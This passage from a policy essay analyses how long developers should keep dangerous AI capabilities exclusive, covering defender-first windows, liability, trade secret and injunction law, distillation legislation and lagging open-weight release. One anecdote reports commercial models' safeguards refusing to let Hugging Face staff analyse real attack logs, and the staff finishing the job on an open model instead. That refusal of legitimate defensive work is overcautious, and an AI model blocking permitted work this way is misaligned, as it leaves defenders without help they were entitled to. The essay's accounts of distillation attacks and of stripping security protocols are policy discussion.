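| 4.8 months | 11 months | 41% | 68% | 70% |
| 2.4 months | 5.5 months | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 months | 5.5 months | 64% | 73% | 73% |

In the first row, extending the window from three months to a year raises the chance of success by 16 percentage points, and extending it further adds almost nothing. Cutting deployment time to two months raises the chance by 27 points, even if the window stays at three months. With a three-month window, halving the defenders' time also helps far more than doubling the attackers' time, though both lead to the same 70% limit as the window grows. A developer that wants a short window to work should spend money on repairs before spending more on slowing rivals.

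In an extreme example from Commey, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year window then succeeds about 11% of the time, and even a permanent one would do no better. Most defenders would get nothing from a year's head start, though announcing one might sound reassuring.

The 4.8 months is an assumption, though Glasswing's early figures are roughly consistent with it. Maintainers had repaired 14% of the serious flaws reported to them by May 22. If repairs came at a constant rate, that implies an average repair time of about five months if the reports were 22 days old on average, or nearly ten if they were all 45 days old. Counting unrecorded repairs would shorten these estimates, and including the time users take to install patches would lengthen them. Anthropic's figure of two weeks to repair an average serious flaw probably counts only completed repairs.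 If two weeks were typical of all reports, maintainers would have repaired far more than 14% of the flaws, unless most reports had arrived only a few days earlier.

The constant rate again makes early success look too likely, because defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch and install it, in that order. If each step takes 1.6 months on average, the average total is still 4.8 months, but the chance that a three-month window succeeds falls from 37% to about 20%. Commey's formula also describes one typical deployment, so it leaves out patches that don't work, partners who leak the model and defenders left outside the window. It can't be used to estimate what share of the world's software is safe.

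His wider comparison takes in the benefits of access, opportunistic misuse and the fact that nobody can recall published weights. He ran it for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs and recorded which policy did best in each:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then public release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
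| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey warns that he chose the ranges to illustrate competing effects and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access does best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. It does best in 38.2% of combinations when the severity of opportunistic misuse is in the highest quarter of its range, and in 2.5% when it is in the lowest. His starting values give a best window of 1.72 years, but he says not to treat this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed.

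### Gans on liability and the length of the window

Commey treats the speed of deployment as fixed, but defenders can choose how hard to work. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs whatever it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. A window gives the bank time to search before the attacker gets the model. Liability, the share of the harm from a breach that the bank has to pay for, determines how well the bank uses that time.

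A policymaker has to choose together the length of the window and the share of the harm that the bank pays for, because each changes the effect of the other. A bank that pays for none of the harm has little reason to search for flaws, so a long window achieves little. Making the bank pay for all of it also has a drawback, because an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly has a reason to strike sooner.

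As an invented example, suppose that moving from half to full liability makes the bank spend another $10 million on security. If the attacker's behaviour stayed the same, this would prevent $15 million of expected harm. But if the attacker responds by hurrying and causes $8 million of extra harm, the net reduction is only $7 million, which is less than the extra spending. This response is why Gans finds that partial liability can be best even when there is a window. During the window the attacker doesn't have the model and can't respond this way, so a longer window justifies at least as much liability as a shorter one, and a long enough window makes full liability best. If delaying wider access is costly, however, a shorter window with partial liability can be better overall.

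Gans finds that when search tools improve for both attackers and defenders, staged access is worthwhile in more situations, but the window need not be longer. Although the model is more dangerous, a defender such as a bank also finds its own flaws sooner, so it may need less time.

Commey's formula can show the same effect. Suppose successful protection is worth *V*, each month of delay costs *k*, and the window has no other benefits. The developer should extend the window until another month would cost more than it adds, which gives

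t = ln(mV/k) / (m + s)

With *V* at $100 million, *k* at $5 million a month and the average times of 4.8 and 5.5 months, the best window is 3.7 months. If better tools make both sides twice as fast, the best window shrinks to 2.7 months. But if delay costs $30 million a month instead, no window is worthwhile at the original speeds, because *mV* is only $21 million. At twice the speed, *mV* is $42 million, and a window of about two weeks becomes worthwhile.

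Gans's bank is more like Cloudflare than a volunteer maintainer because it owns its code, pays its own security staff and loses money after a breach. Making volunteers liable would probably lead some of them to stop maintaining the software. For them, paid help with checking and patching has to take the place of liability. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process reports. But the $4 million in donations was small compared with the $100 million in credits for a model whose main strength was finding more flaws.

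### How much of this applies to biology

A defender-first window works in cybersecurity because once a user installs a patch, no model can exploit the flaw it fixes. Biological weapons exploit weaknesses in the human body, which cannot be patched like software. Researchers may be able to develop a vaccine or treatment for a particular disease, but they then have to test it, manufacture it and give it to people, and an attacker may choose a different disease.

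This changes the result of Commey's formula considerably. If protection takes five years on average and attackers still need 5.5 months to find a substitute, a head start succeeds at most about 8% of the time, however long it lasts. These figures are again illustrative, but no realistic extension makes up for such a slow response. Attackers may also need much longer in biology than in hacking, because besides getting advice from a model, they have to make and spread a real organism.

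Defenders in biology also have less need of the dangerous capability itself than defenders in cybersecurity do. Someone protecting a network has to look for the same flaws as an attacker, but a hospital preparing for an outbreak doesn't need instructions for making a pathogen more infectious. A developer can therefore help most biological defenders with diagnosis, vaccine design or disease monitoring while withholding the most dangerous assistance. There are exceptions, since vaccine researchers sometimes need to know how a pathogen might change.

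*International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses biology and cybersecurity together when it considers limiting some products to vetted organisations. The report also finds it uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* proposes three levels of access for hacking tools, the strictest of which limits the most dangerous tools to selected defenders. That level could also suit biology, but in cybersecurity a developer can plan to relax it as fixes are installed more widely. Wider access to a capability that would help someone build a biological weapon may never become safe.

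Some general biological defences have a completion date. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, hospitals can stockpile protective equipment, and governments can set up monitoring that detects an outbreak early. A developer could reasonably hold back a capability while others put these in place. But these defences reduce the damage from an attack without removing the underlying weakness, so completing them justifies reviewing the restriction but not automatically lifting it.

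## Choosing between trade secrecy and a fixed legal term

A developer can keep a capability exclusive without applying to anyone. US trade secret law protects a model's weights from the first day, with no end date, if the developer takes reasonable steps to guard them. Copyrights and patents last for a term fixed by law. A fixed term could suit a dangerous capability, because defenders, customers and rivals would know when exclusivity ends. But the existing terms last for years or decades, and none of them fits a file of weights very well.

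ICLE describes how companies combine these rights in one AI system. Copyright covers source code and documentation, patents cover some algorithms and model designs, and trade secrecy covers training data, settings and efficient training methods. Congress has also created rights for single industries, including one in 1984 for chip layouts and one in 2010 for biologic drugs, which are made from living cells. The table compares all five under US law.

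| Legal form | What it protects | What the owner must disclose | Independent development by others | How long it lasts | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Valuable information that the owner keeps secret | Nothing | Allowed | No set end | Anyone who has the information can use it |
| Copyright | Original human expression, such as source code | Nothing, or a partly blacked-out copy to register software | Allowed | 95 years from publication for most corporate works | Anyone who has a copy can reproduce it |
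| Patent | New inventions | Enough for a skilled person to reproduce the invention | Not allowed | 20 years from filing | Anyone can use the published invention |
| Chip-layout right | The layout of circuits on a chip | Material that identifies the layout | Allowed | 10 years from registration or first commercial use, whichever is earlier | Anyone can copy the layout |
| Biologic exclusivity | An approved drug, against copies that rely on its test results | Test results, to the regulator | Allowed, with a full set of new trials | 12 years from first approval | The regulator can approve such copies |

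Most corporate works are works made for hire, which employees create as part of their jobs. Their copyright lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first, so code that a company never publishes is protected for 120 years. These terms are far too long for AI. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months. Ninety-five years is at least 160 times as long as that gap, and even the ten years of protection for a chip layout is at least 17 times as long.

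A term can also end without giving the public anything. When the copyright in a closed-source program expires, anyone may copy it, but the owner has no duty to hand over a copy. Patents avoid this problem because the patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after filing, long before the patent ends.

### How replication speed affects each form

Federal trade secret law forbids taking a secret by improper means such as theft, bribery or misrepresentation. It permits independent development and reverse engineering (examining a product to learn how it works). If a rival independently trains an equally capable model, both companies can still treat their own weights as secrets and sue a thief, but neither is the only source of the capability. Protection ends once the information is generally known, for example after a leaked file has spread widely.

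A fixed term binds imitators until it expires, even if they could have copied the capability sooner. How much difference this makes depends on whether the term also binds people who develop the capability independently. Suppose lawful rivals need *L* months to match a capability without copying it, and a new legal right lasts *F* months, after which the developer must publish the weights. The table shows how long the developer remains the only lawful source when *F* is 24 months.

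| Legal form | Rivals need 5 months | Rivals need 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret (*L*) | 5 months | 36 months |
| Right against copying only (the shorter of *L* and *F*) | 5 months | 24 months |
| Right against copying and independent development (*F*) | 24 months | 24 months |

A legal right to stop rivals from developing a capability independently would work like a patent on the capability itself. Real patents are narrower because they cover particular techniques, and a rival may reach the same capability with a different one. If rivals need five months to develop the capability, such a right keeps them out for another 19. Criminals and intelligence services would ignore it, and a US right would not stop a Chinese developer from building and publishing a model in China. The right would stop some companies that vet their customers and block dangerous requests while failing to stop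 criminals, which is close to the opposite of what a restriction on a dangerous capability should do.

A right that only bars copying never keeps the developer the only source for longer than secrecy would, and it opens the capability earlier when rivals are slow. Nordhaus's trade-off between incentive and access therefore matters only when *L* is longer than *F*. In return, the developer gets more protection against leaks. If its weights leak and spread, trade secret law soon stops protecting them against strangers, but under a fixed term the developer could still sue a company that sold access to the leaked model.

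### Head-start injunctions

When someone misuses a trade secret, a US court can order them to stop using it, but the court has to decide how long the order should last, especially if the secret is about to become public anyway. The leading case on this question is *Winston Research Corporation v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company* (1965), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

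Mincom, a division of the company now called 3M, spent four years developing an unusually precise tape recorder. The head of the programme then left and founded Winston Research with Mincom's former sales manager. They hired many of Mincom's technicians and built an equally precise machine in about 14 months. A district court found that they had used Mincom's secrets and barred them from using those secrets for two years.

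Both companies appealed. Winston argued that no ban was justified once Mincom's own sales had revealed how the machine worked. Mincom, citing its four years of work, wanted a permanent ban, or at least three years from the end of the appeal. The appeals court kept the ban at two years. It reasoned that the ban should last about as long as a lawful competitor would need to build a comparable machine after the details became public. A ban of that length would take away Winston's head start without keeping the technicians from using their skills for longer than necessary.

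The judges thought Winston's 14 months were a fair measure of that time. They accepted a somewhat longer ban, partly because outsiders would need time to work out how Mincom's machine was built.

In *Lamb-Weston, Inc. v. McCain Foods, Ltd* (1991), the Ninth Circuit applied the same test to curly french fries. Lamb-Weston had developed a spiral blade and a system that used water to feed potatoes through it. McCain hired the contractor who made the blades, and a former Lamb-Weston employee had allegedly given McCain a confidential patent application. A judge barred McCain from making or selling the fries anywhere in the world for eight months while the case continued.

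McCain argued that its head start was at most a year from April 19, 1990, so the ban should end on April 19, 1991, about three weeks after it began. The appeals court disagreed, because Lamb-Weston had needed about a year and a half to develop the blade and a ban could last longer than McCain proposed if necessary to remove McCain's advantage. The court also upheld the worldwide ban, because sales in new markets would have let McCain profit from its head start there.

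Courts can set different periods for different parts of a product. In *K-2 Ski Company v. Head Ski Co* (1974), the district court barred a ski maker for two years from using one secret and for one year from using another, based on how long lawful development would have taken. A court could likewise set a short ban on using stolen weights that others will soon match and a longer ban on using a training method that nobody else has found.

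In these cases, courts based the length of a ban on the time a rival would need to catch up independently, rather than on the owner's costs. The judges in the Winston case gave no weight to the argument that companies need secrecy to protect their investment in research. They based protection on the confidence between employer and employee. In 1974 the US Supreme Court recognised encouraging invention as one purpose of trade secret law, but the Ninth Circuit still used the head-start test in 1991. A developer that asked for a longer ban because it had not yet broken even would find little support in these decisions.

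The test gives short periods when applied to AI. If someone stole a hacking model that lawful rivals would match in 4 to 7 months, a court that followed these cases would probably order a ban of about that length. The Lamb-Weston judges also noted that, under the commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that most states have adopted, an injunction is inappropriate when a good-faith competitor has already caught up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a thief who had stolen Mythos could have argued that there was no head start left to remove. Anthropic could have replied that GPT-5.5 was a different model with different strengths. A court would have needed tests of the specific capability to decide.

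Courts are also slow. Lamb-Weston sued in January 1991 and got its temporary ban in late March. The Winston appeal ended 16 months after the original judgment, and developers might release and replace several generations of AI models in that time. A ban on one company also does little once the weights are on the internet, where courts usually can't identify the attackers.

The Winston decision left departing staff with considerable freedom. The judges held that Mincom's detailed specifications were secret but its general approach wasn't, because any competent engineer would have chosen it. They also rejected the part of the ban that covered knowledge of Mincom's mistakes and of what not to do. On that reasoning, an AI researcher who changes jobs can't bring along the old company's exact training settings but may be free to avoid experiments that failed there, which could save the new employer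 a lot of time.

### Whether anyone owns weights and outputs

Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright mostly doesn't cover weights or outputs, the two things users can get from a developer. If they are correct, a copyright-style term for AI would have to be a new legal right.

US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produces from a prompt alone, because the machine determines how to carry out the instruction. Henderson and Lemley apply similar reasoning to model weights. Engineers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers in the file. US law also excludes procedures and methods of operation from copyright, and weights are largely functional because they turn an input into an output.

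The best counterargument is that weights are like object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. People can't read object code either, yet copying it infringes copyright. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code comes from source code that a programmer wrote line by line, whereas nobody wrote the weights. A developer might also claim the weights as a database of its training material. Henderson and Lemley consider that claim weak, partly because AI companies try to prevent their models from storing copies of that material and tend to argue in court that such copying is rare.

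No cited court decision settles the legal status of model weights, so a developer could still win on this point, but Meta's experience suggests that a win might not help much. When the weights of its first Llama model spread without permission in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to websites hosting them. It gave up as copies multiplied and some recipients contested the notices.

The lack of copyright matters less for weights that stay on the developer's servers, because trade secret law still forbids stealing them. It matters much more for outputs, because developers send them to customers every day and many companies' terms give the user any rights in them.

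### What licence terms can still do

Developers try to fill the gap with contracts. Google's terms forbid customers from using its Gemini service to build competing models, and Microsoft's forbid using its AI services to train any other AI service. Meta's licence for Llama 2 banned using the model's outputs to improve other language models, but Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024.

A developer that hosts its model can enforce such terms by closing accounts. Going to court is harder, and Henderson and Lemley found no developer that had sought damages or an injunction for breach of them. One obstacle is preemption, under which federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that create much the same rights as copyright. A contract that forbids copying outputs may conflict with copyright law if that law leaves them free to copy, and US appeals courts disagree about when such a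 conflict exists. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to be harder to enforce than bans on harmful use. A ban on writing malware is therefore more likely to be enforceable than a ban on training a rival model, although the second may be worth more to the developer.

A contract also binds only the people who agree to it. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies have bought logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. If a customer sells such logs to a broker, who sells them to a rival developer, the original developer can close the customer's account and perhaps sue for breach of contract. It has no contract with the rival, but it could sue the rival directly if it owned a copyright in the outputs.

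Henderson and Lemley don't object to these terms being weak. They think enforceable terms would discourage honest research, restrict competition and give companies something like a copyright that Congress never granted. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid. This is a strong argument against private rules on competition, but weak terms are more worrying for misuse, because a developer that has published its weights can't close a user's account and may have no legal remedy either.

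### Government action on distillation in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Defense One (2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. OpenAI told a congressional committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil US models.

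Existing laws are poorly suited to these cases. Using a fake account may count as misrepresentation, one of the improper means in trade secret law, but the developer must also show that the copier took something secret. That is hard to show because the developer sends outputs to every paying customer. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese article on the US response, adds that a developer would struggle to prove which outputs produced which ability in the rival's model. It also notes that prosecuting people overseas is hard under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law.

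Congress and the White House have treated distillation mainly as a question of national security. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the House on April 15, is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key features of closed American models. According to Legisletter's summary, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, the bill defines an extraction attack as querying a closed model to replicate it or train a competitor while evading the owner's access controls. The government would have to assess such attacks and publish a list of those responsible. It could then add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, or impose sanctions that block their property, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

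The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* dates the approval to April 22. The next day, Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling US models on an industrial scale. He made the accusation in a memorandum to heads of government departments and promised the government would work with American AI companies to identify such activity, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). The memorandum gave developers no new right to sue.

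Congress had apparently not passed the bill by November 15, when Hansen (2026) urged its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a separate bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write guidance on preventing distillation.

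Sanctions might deter a large company that needs American chips or customers, and unlike a contract, they can apply to a company that never agreed to a developer's terms. But the definition of an attack might not cover a company that only buys logs of honest conversations, because it may not be evading any access controls. Sanctions are also slow. According to Legisletter, the first public names would come up to 210 days after the bill becomes law, which is about as long as the top of AISI's range for the hacking lag. And unlike the length of a head-start injunction, the length of the punishment isn't tied to the time the copier saved.

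The case for treating all distillation as theft is also weaker than officials have made it sound. Distillation is a standard way to make smaller, cheaper models, and American companies do it too. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, a US developer, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own. A right against distillation would need to distinguish ordinary use of another model's outputs from systematic copying of a capability, and the difference will often be one of degree.

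Safety is a better reason to act than lost sales. ASIS quotes Kratsios's warning that distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". An unfiltered copy of a hacking model is more dangerous than a second hosted model with good filters, even if both take the same amount of business from the original developer.

### Timed exclusivity by contract

Software companies already have a way to promise that exclusivity will end. MariaDB, a database company, introduced the Business Source License in the 2010s. A company that uses it publishes its source code at once. Anyone can read, change and test the code, but may use it in a live product only as the company permits. Each version switches to an open-source licence on a date the company names at the start, or four years after that version's first public release under the Business Source License, whichever comes first.

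The switch happens without any further decision by the company. Users already have the code and the licence, so the company can't withdraw the promise, and the switch still happens if the company goes bankrupt. Each version has its own date, so a new release doesn't delay the opening of an old one.

In August 2023, HashiCorp moved its products to this licence, including Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud computing. The licence barred other companies from using new versions to compete with HashiCorp. Some of those companies built a competing tool, OpenTofu, from the last version of Terraform released under the old open licence. HashiCorp's copyright didn't stop them because the old licence allowed them to use that code. They released OpenTofu in January 2024, so customers had a substitute after five months, more than three years before the first restricted version of Terraform was due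 to come under an open licence.

The licence can't simply be applied to model weights, because it relies on copyright in the source code. If weights have no copyright, a stranger who downloads them may be free to ignore the conditions. The licence also makes the product public on the first day, which is harmless for most software but would give attackers a dangerous capability, and a ban on commercial use won't deter them. Four years is also a very long time in AI. A four-year term on the model behind the first ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, would have run until November 2026.

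A developer could copy the automatic end date of a fixed legal term without the early publication. It could give the weights to an independent custodian, with instructions to publish them on a set day unless certain conditions apply. Only the people named in such a contract could enforce it, so the developer would need to include somebody with a reason to insist on publication, such as a group of security companies.

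### What a short fixed term for weights would need

A law could give developers a short-term right to stop others from copying model weights, based more on the protection for chip layouts than on copyright for books. Developers would have a remedy against companies that use leaked weights, and in exchange they would publish the model when the term ended.

Registration would fix the starting date. Under the chip-layout law, an owner loses protection unless it registers within two years of the first commercial use, but an AI model may be obsolete by then. A sensible deadline would be a few weeks after the model is first used for real work, including inside the company, so that the developer couldn't gain extra months by delaying the first sale. The developer could register a hash, a short code computed from the file. The hash would reveal nothing about the weights, but people could later use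 it to check whether the published file was the registered one. Updates would get their own terms, but a capability would still become public when the term ended for the first model that had it.

The public also needs some assurance that a working model will exist when the term ends. A developer could deposit the weights and the software that runs them, since DialoGPT showed that one is of little use without the other. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. A deposit would therefore be cheap, but an archive of such portable, unreleased models would be a very attractive target for thieves. For dangerous models, it would be safer to leave the file with the developer and require a large payment if the developer failed to produce a file that matched the hash. The payment would have to exceed whatever the developer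 could gain by withholding the model.

A duty to publish would require less disclosure than a patent does, because the developer could keep its training method secret and so retain an advantage in building the next model. Publication would also bring legal risks. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out in *Untangling AI Openness* that closed developers can hide their training data as a trade secret, while open ones give copyright owners evidence to use in lawsuits. People can sometimes extract near-copies of training material from published weights. Developers would probably ask for immunity from copyright claims, and authors and publishers would have good reason to object.

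A voluntary scheme would mainly attract developers whose rivals could soon catch up. Under the 24-month term in the earlier example, a developer whose rivals need five months would gain extra protection against leaks and give up little by publishing a two-year-old model, which it might have published anyway once the model had fallen behind. A developer whose rivals need 36 months would lose a year as the only source, so it would stay with trade secrecy. The term would therefore shorten exclusivity for almost nobody. Only a compulsory duty to publish would affect developers with long leads, and they would oppose it most strongly.

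A duty to disclose would need an exception for cases where disclosure is dangerous, and US patent law has a useful precedent. If publishing an invention would harm national security, the government can order the applicant to keep it secret and withhold the patent. In peacetime each order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it. The applicant can claim compensation.

For AI weights, a year is too long between reviews. An order lasting three to six months would be better, renewed only if new tests showed that publication would still give attackers substantially more than they could get elsewhere. The developer shouldn't profit from the delay, or it would have a reason to exaggerate the danger. During an extension, it could be required to license the model on fair terms to other hosts with the same safeguards, so that its commercial exclusivity still ended on the original date.

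The exception should also delay the duty to publish without banning publication. Nobel and colleagues note that courts have protected source code as speech, and it is unclear whether that protection extends to model weights. A government that forbids a willing developer to publish may have to defend the order in court, whereas excusing a developer from publishing does not raise the question.

For a capability that would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the extensions might continue indefinitely, and the fixed term would limit only the developer's exclusive right to sell it.

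## Releasing a capability once it lags behind the best models

Under lagging release, a developer publishes a model once it has fallen a set distance behind the best models. The exclusive period is therefore shorter when the field moves quickly, whereas a fixed legal term lasts the same number of months at any pace. Unlike copyright, which protects a particular work, lagging release protects a developer's lead, and little of that lead remains once newer models have overtaken the old one.

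The developer has to decide what counts as falling behind. It could publish a model when:

- it releases a newer one itself
- anyone publishes open weights that are equally good
- the best models pull ahead by a set amount on a benchmark

### How the trigger changes the date

The table applies these triggers to Mythos Preview, counting from its announcement on April 7, 2026. Anthropic never promised to publish the model's weights, so the release dates are hypothetical.

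| Trigger | Event | Release date | Exclusive period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model from Anthropic | Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | 63 days |
| Equal open model for writing exploits | GLM-5.3 | Second half of August 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Equal open model for hacking in general | None clearly by the end of October 2026 | Not yet | More than 6 months |
| Best models complete hacking tasks four times as long | Two doublings of task length | About March 2027 | About 11 months |

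The last row assumes that the length of hacking tasks keeps doubling every 5.7 months, as Lyptus Research found. If task length doubles every *d* months, and the developer waits until the best models can handle tasks *k* times as long, the wait is

d × log₂ k

which here is 5.7 × 2 = 11.4 months. If progress sped up so that task length doubled every two months, the wait would shrink to four months. That is a serious drawback for a dangerous capability, because volunteers don't check and install patches faster just because models are improving faster. Defenders would get the least time when the field was moving most quickly. If progress stalled, the developer could keep the model exclusive indefinitely.

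If a developer must publish a model's weights once it releases a newer model, the timing depends on its own release schedule. Under this rule, the developer of Mythos Preview would have had to publish the weights when open-source maintainers had fixed only 97 of about 1,600 reported flaws. A developer could also delay publication by calling its next model a minor update, and one that stopped making models would never have to publish its last one.

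The equal-model trigger is harder for a developer to manipulate, because someone else has to release an equally good model first. But it benefits the public least, since people can already download that other model. The developer also has to specify in advance which capability must be matched, because exploit writing and hacking in general would give different release dates.

### What developers have promised and delivered

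Elon Musk's company xAI has come closest to announcing a policy of lagging release. It launched its Grok chatbot to a small group of users in November 2023. Musk later promised to open it within a week, as TRT World's *Elon Musk's xAI to release ChatGPT rival Grok publicly* reported, and xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024. When he launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said xAI would open each version once the next was fully out. It published the weights of Grok 2.5 that August, and Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months.

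In February 2026, when that time was nearly up, Musk answered "Yes" to a question about whether xAI would open Grok 3, according to LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). It is unclear whether xAI then released the weights. Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026) reports that in July xAI opened the code of Grok Build, a programming assistant that runs on Grok 4.5. People can inspect and change the assistant's code, but they don't get the model. By then xAI had released at least two versions newer than Grok 3, so a strict rule to publish a model once a newer one came out would already have required xAI to publish Grok 3. Musk's rule was looser because xAI decides when a model is fully out.

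OpenAI instead built new models to publish and kept its best ones closed. It released the two new models, called gpt-oss, with open weights on August 5, 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was behind its closed models, including GPT-5, which came out two days later. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that OpenAI had postponed the release over safety concerns. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI retrained the model adversarially to see what an attacker might get out of it.

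The French developer Mistral opened hosted access to a preview of Mistral Large 4 on October 6, 2026, and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gave the release date as October 27. Mistral released the weights on October 29, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

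| Model | Hosted access | Weights | Delay | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2.5 | 2024 | August 2025 | At least 7 months | Commercial: xAI waited for Grok 3 to mature |
| gpt-oss | No earlier access | August 5, 2025 | None | Safety concerns postponed the whole launch |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | 11 days | Unclear |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 6, 2026 | October 29, 2026 | 23 days | Security tests and unfinished training |

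Only Grok 2.5 fully counts as a lagging release. Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 were still their developers' newest large models when the weights came out, so their delays were short periods of staged access.

Mistral had a safety reason and a product reason to wait. It planned for security experts and government authorities to test a less restricted version before the public release, and ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete. Mistral was also still training the model. Over those three weeks, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, rose from 28% to 41%, so anyone who tested only the October 6 version assessed a weaker model than the one Mistral published.

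Mistral also kept part of its commercial exclusivity. Companies that want to sell access to the model need a separate licence from Mistral, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

### Why a model can lag and still be dangerous

Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, and open models stay eight months behind. Open models can then complete tasks a quarter as long. Suppose also that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 16-hour hacking tasks unaided.

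| Months after the best model becomes dangerous | Best model | Open model eight months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 | 32 hours | 8 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours | 16 hours |
| 12 | 128 hours | 32 hours |

The open model can always complete tasks a quarter as long as the leader can, but it becomes dangerous in month eight. A developer who considered only the model's distance from the leader would see no reason to stop, because its predecessors were just as far behind. A different pace of progress would change the ratio but not the delay. If task length doubled every 5.7 months, the open model would complete tasks 38% as long, and it would still become dangerous eight months after the leader.

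A model can lag behind the best models and still have nearly the same dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI's gpt-oss shows. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, on OpenAI's test of the practical knowledge and troubleshooting needed for dangerous biology, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, a leading closed model that OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The release of GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss made gpt-oss look further behind, but gpt-oss remained just as useful to someone planning a biological attack.

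A lag gives defenders time to prepare, and the value of that time depends on the threat. If repairs take 4.8 months on average, and each unfinished repair has a constant chance of being completed, defenders complete about 81% of them during an eight-month lag. If protection takes five years on average, as it might for a new biological threat, they complete about 12% of it. Both figures assume that defenders have the capability from the first day and that attackers don't find a substitute before the release.

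Waiting to release a capability until it lags behind the best models reduces the danger in a direct contest like the one Landolt and colleagues simulated, because a defender with a better model is more likely to find a flaw first. But a better model doesn't let a hospital neutralize a pathogen that someone made with a weaker one.

### The dispute over keeping open models behind

The main argument for keeping open models behind the best closed ones is that a developer can't recall published weights. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said when he released Large 4 that "it's impossible to contain access" afterwards, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. If closed models come first, everyone knows more about the risks by the time open models reach the same level. Even AI Frontiers, which published the case against such a policy,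 accepts that the risks of less advanced models are better understood than those of the leading ones.

The essay objects that the policy makes everyone depend on a few companies for the best AI. Outsiders can examine an open model for hidden faults, adapt it to their own work and run it without sending private data to its developer. If open models must always lag behind the best ones, people who need to do any of this have to accept a worse model. New laws can have the same effect without banning open models, because a developer that can't control copies of its model will find it harder to comply with rules on export or liability for misuse.

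The essay therefore recommends that governments permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if there is strong evidence that it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. People other than developers can also prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can fix flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients for dangerous weapons.

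Commey recounts that after the intrusion of July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events using commercial hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which also kept the evidence inside the company. This supports the essay's point about dependence. But GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models at hacking, so the open model that defenders needed for this job didn't have to match the best ones.

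The essay's claim about danger has held up less well. In August 2025, it said that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". Zhang reports that by February 2026, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help state programmes with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. That is much weaker evidence than showing that the model would help, but GLM-5.3 later came close to Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits, so developers can no longer treat the risk as speculative, at least for hacking. The essay's argument about dependence is still persuasive because it doesn't rely on the risk being small.

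### When an equal model is already open

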